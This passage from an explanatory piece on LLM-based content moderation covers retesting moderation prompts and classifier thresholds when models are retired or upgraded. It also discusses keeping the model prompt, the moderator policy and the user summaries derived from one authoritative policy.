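A policy may also need retesting even when nobody has edited it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that vendors have been retiring commercial models roughly every 12 months, forcing products built on them to switch to new ones. The new model may interpret the same policy differently.

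*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at Tursio, which makes business search software. Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". After Tursio made its instructions more explicit, the prompts passed every test on GPT-4.1.

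The original score of 100% is slightly inflated because the company had developed its prompts on the old model. A similar change could still matter in moderation. If an old model had inferred that posts condemning a slur were acceptable, a more literal model might remove them until the policy explicitly allowed them. On a platform with a million posts a day, a 2% change would affect 20,000 decisions a day.

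Evidence from other tasks suggests that much of the wording developed for one model also works on others, but not reliably. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* tested shortened prompts on six models and found that "transfer is the common case", though one prompt developed on Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five others. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of others by an average of 1.4% on a test of reasoning about sentences. Edits that correct one model's tendencies may therefore not help its successor.

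Before the old model is retired, the team should run both models on the golden set and on a large sample of recent posts, using the same policy. Experts then read the cases where the models' labels differ. If the new model has misapplied a clear clause, the prompt needs revision. But the difference may instead come from an ambiguity in the policy that the old model happened to resolve as the experts wanted.

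Classifiers need the same check. OpenAI's moderation guide says the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, so custom policies based on the model's scores may need recalibrating. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.8 for violence could start removing more or fewer posts after an upgrade, even if the platform changes nothing itself.

### One text or two

Wording that works for a model may not suit the people who apply or obey the policy. A model can process a 3,000-word policy before every decision, whereas a moderator has to remember most of it. Users need even less detail, but they need to know before posting whether something is allowed.

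Models are also sensitive to differences in a policy's wording and formatting that people would ignore. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of a policy with nearly the same meaning and had it label requests for playlists. Its labels were most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. Versions with altered punctuation and shorter phrasing led to almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but the model labelled some of the same requests differently. Choosing between these two versions would barely change average accuracy but could decide whether a particular user's request was blocked.

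They also warn that policy writers may start to prefer rules that models process easily, even when they fit the platform's aims less well. Keeping a separate text for the model reduces that pressure, since it can have extra structure and examples without adding them to the version everyone else reads.

But separate texts can end up stating different rules. Each time a team fixes a model's misreading by changing only the prompt, it may add a rule that moderators have never seen. Summaries for users can also omit parts of the policy. The 116-word clause on dangerous activities might become "Don't dare people to do dangerous things or explain how", which is easy to remember but leaves out the exception for safety advice, so someone might delete a useful warning about the choking challenge.

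It is safest to keep every rule in one authoritative policy and derive the prompt and the user summary from it. Each clause keeps the same number in all three, and an edit to the policy isn't finished until someone has checked the other two. The prompt can explain or illustrate a rule but can't add one. To test whether the prompt has drifted from the policy, the team can have the model label the same posts twice, first using the prompt and then the full policy, while moderators label them using the policy alone. If the prompt leads to removals that the policy doesn't support, users are being punished under an unpublished rule.
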